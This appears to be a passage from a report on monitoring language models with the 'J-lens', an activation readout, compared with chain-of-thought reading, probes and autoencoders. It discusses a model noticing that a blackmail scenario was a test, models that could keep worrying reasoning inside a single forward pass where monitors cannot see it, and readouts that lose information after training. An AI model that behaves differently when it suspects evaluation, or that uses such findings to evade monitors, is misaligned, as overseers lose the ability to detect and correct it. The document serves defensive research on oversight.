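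In one of these, the model saw a program that rewarded even numbers. When the user asked for a random odd number, the model answered 42. The J-lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", but the auditor judged this too little evidence that the model thought it was being evaluated. The auditor averaged 4.5 points on this transcript with the J-lens and 10.0 with the autoencoder. In the other transcript, someone wrote in English about drinking vodka alone at night, and the model replied in Russian. According to the autoencoder, the model had represented the user as Russian even before reading "vodka", but the J-lens showed no Russian-related words that early. The auditor averaged 6.0 with the J-lens and 9.9 with the autoencoder.

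The test favoured the autoencoder, because researchers had used autoencoder readings to decide which claims were correct. If the autoencoder invented the early evidence that the user was Russian, the J-lens correctly showed nothing. Six transcripts are too few to settle this, but they show that someone using only the J-lens would have reached a different conclusion about what the model was thinking.

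The lists also leave out how the words relate to one another and to the situation. "Fake" appeared in the blackmail test, in the search results and in the case of the invented bug. In the first two, it seems to describe something the model had been given, and in the third, something the model was doing. A monitor that counted the word would treat a model that detects a deception the same as one that commits it. A person or another model has to read the surrounding text to tell the difference.

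The readout is mostly noise in the early layers, so if a model selects a harmful action there, the monitor can detect it only if later layers represent it in a word-like form. Words that appear only in the last few layers give little warning.

### Comparison with reading the model's reasoning

The most obvious alternative is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Nanda considers this incredibly useful for monitoring current models. A single forward pass allows only a limited number of steps, so the hardest tasks push the model to reason in text that people can read.

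In 71% of runs of the blackmail test, the model wrote that the scenario was a test, so anyone reading its reasoning would usually have noticed the suspicion without a lens. The lens showed the suspicion earlier, and could show it in runs where the model didn't write it down. But a written sentence such as "this is clearly a test" is much less ambiguous than the word "fake" in the lens's list.

A monitor that reads both the J-space and the model's written output should catch more deliberate reasoning than a monitor that reads either alone. The ablation results on maths problems suggest that a model is more likely to have to keep an intermediate result in the J-space if it doesn't write that result down.

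Reading the J-space and reading a model's written reasoning are both weak at catching routine actions, which take few steps and so give the model little reason to write about them or work through them in the J-space. Nanda doesn't expect written reasoning to remain reliable forever, because larger models can do more within one forward pass and could keep the most worrying steps there. Future models might also reason by feeding vectors back to themselves instead of words. The J-lens might then be needed more, but Nanda points out that heavy training of this kind could make the model's representations drift away from human language, in which case a lens based on words might stop working too.

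### Probes, autoencoders and text decoders

Other tools for reading activations differ mainly in what researchers have to know or pay for in advance.

| Tool | What it produces | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens | A ranked list of single words | One matrix per layer, computed once | Misses concepts without a one-token name, and relations |
| Linear probe | A score for one chosen concept | Labelled examples of that concept | Finds only what someone thought to look for |
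| Sparse autoencoder | A list of active features | Expensive training, then a label for each feature | Labels can be wrong |
| Natural-language decoder | Sentences describing the activation | Usually further model training, and more computing for each reading | May invent details |

A probe is the most promising complement for routine behaviour because it isn't limited to the J-space. In the experiment where Claude imagined that JavaScript was Python, a probe still detected JavaScript after the researchers removed its J-space component. But a probe for misbehaviour needs examples of that misbehaviour, and it may read information the model doesn't act on. Mosafer (2026) observes in *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* that a probe can detect that a request is dangerous about equally well in a model that refuses it and in one that complies.

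Researchers can use the J-lens to help interpret sparse autoencoder features. One feature responded most strongly to passages of scientific writing, so researchers might have labelled it as technical prose. When Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to the feature, the top words included "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and the passages turned out to include hoax and April Fools' papers. The feature was also active in the blackmail scenario. When it was suppressed, the model wrote that it was being tested in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28 of 50.

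The J-lens takes much less computation than the alternatives that don't need labels. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, a LessWrong post by a research engineer, reports that it adds almost nothing to the computation needed to generate text if the monitor checks only a small set of words. With a residual stream of 5,000 numbers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a full word list takes about 525 million multiplications for each layer and position. Checking 100 words with vectors computed in advance takes 500,000. But someone has to choose those words in advance, so the monitor loses the lens's main advantage over a probe.

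When researchers combine monitors, whether the monitors miss different plans can matter more than how accurate each one is. In the invented example where half the plans are routine, the risk is 0.51% when the J-lens raises no alarm. A second monitor could have the same false alarm rate and make its errors independently. If it also detects 90% of deliberated plans and 10% of routine ones, the risk when neither monitor raises an alarm is 0.43%. If it instead detects 60% of each kind, that risk falls to 0.21%, although its overall detection rate is only ten percentage points higher. Real monitors rarely make independent errors, and two tools that both look for word-like content may well miss the same plans.

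### Training and the readout

A developer who finds worrying words in the readout might train the model until they disappear, but the behaviour could remain. There is little evidence so far on whether training against a J-lens readout has this effect.

*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) proposed using the J-space to compare how well models recognise dangerous requests, because tests of a model's replies cover only the behaviour that happens to occur. Mosafer adapted the method to four families of small models (135 million to 1.5 billion parameters). He measured how well safety-related words in the readout distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, before and after training the models to refuse harmful requests. In one version of this training, he also penalised words about harm in the readout.

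The penalty made no measurable difference. In one of the four models, training made refusals almost universal while the readout's ability to recognise danger fell to chance, with or without the penalty. In the other three, recognition stayed about the same or improved. The drop to chance was seen in only one run with the penalty and one without, and Mosafer found that such scores could change a great deal depending on which safety words he counted. The experiment can't show what would happen in a large model or under a stronger penalty.

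It does suggest that a readout can become less informative even when nobody is training against it and the model's visible behaviour is improving. The honesty words that reflection training brought into Haiku's J-space would not have been a good measure of its honesty either, since most of its improvement on the deception test remained after their removal. A developer who relies on the lens would therefore have to retest it on known cases after each round of training.
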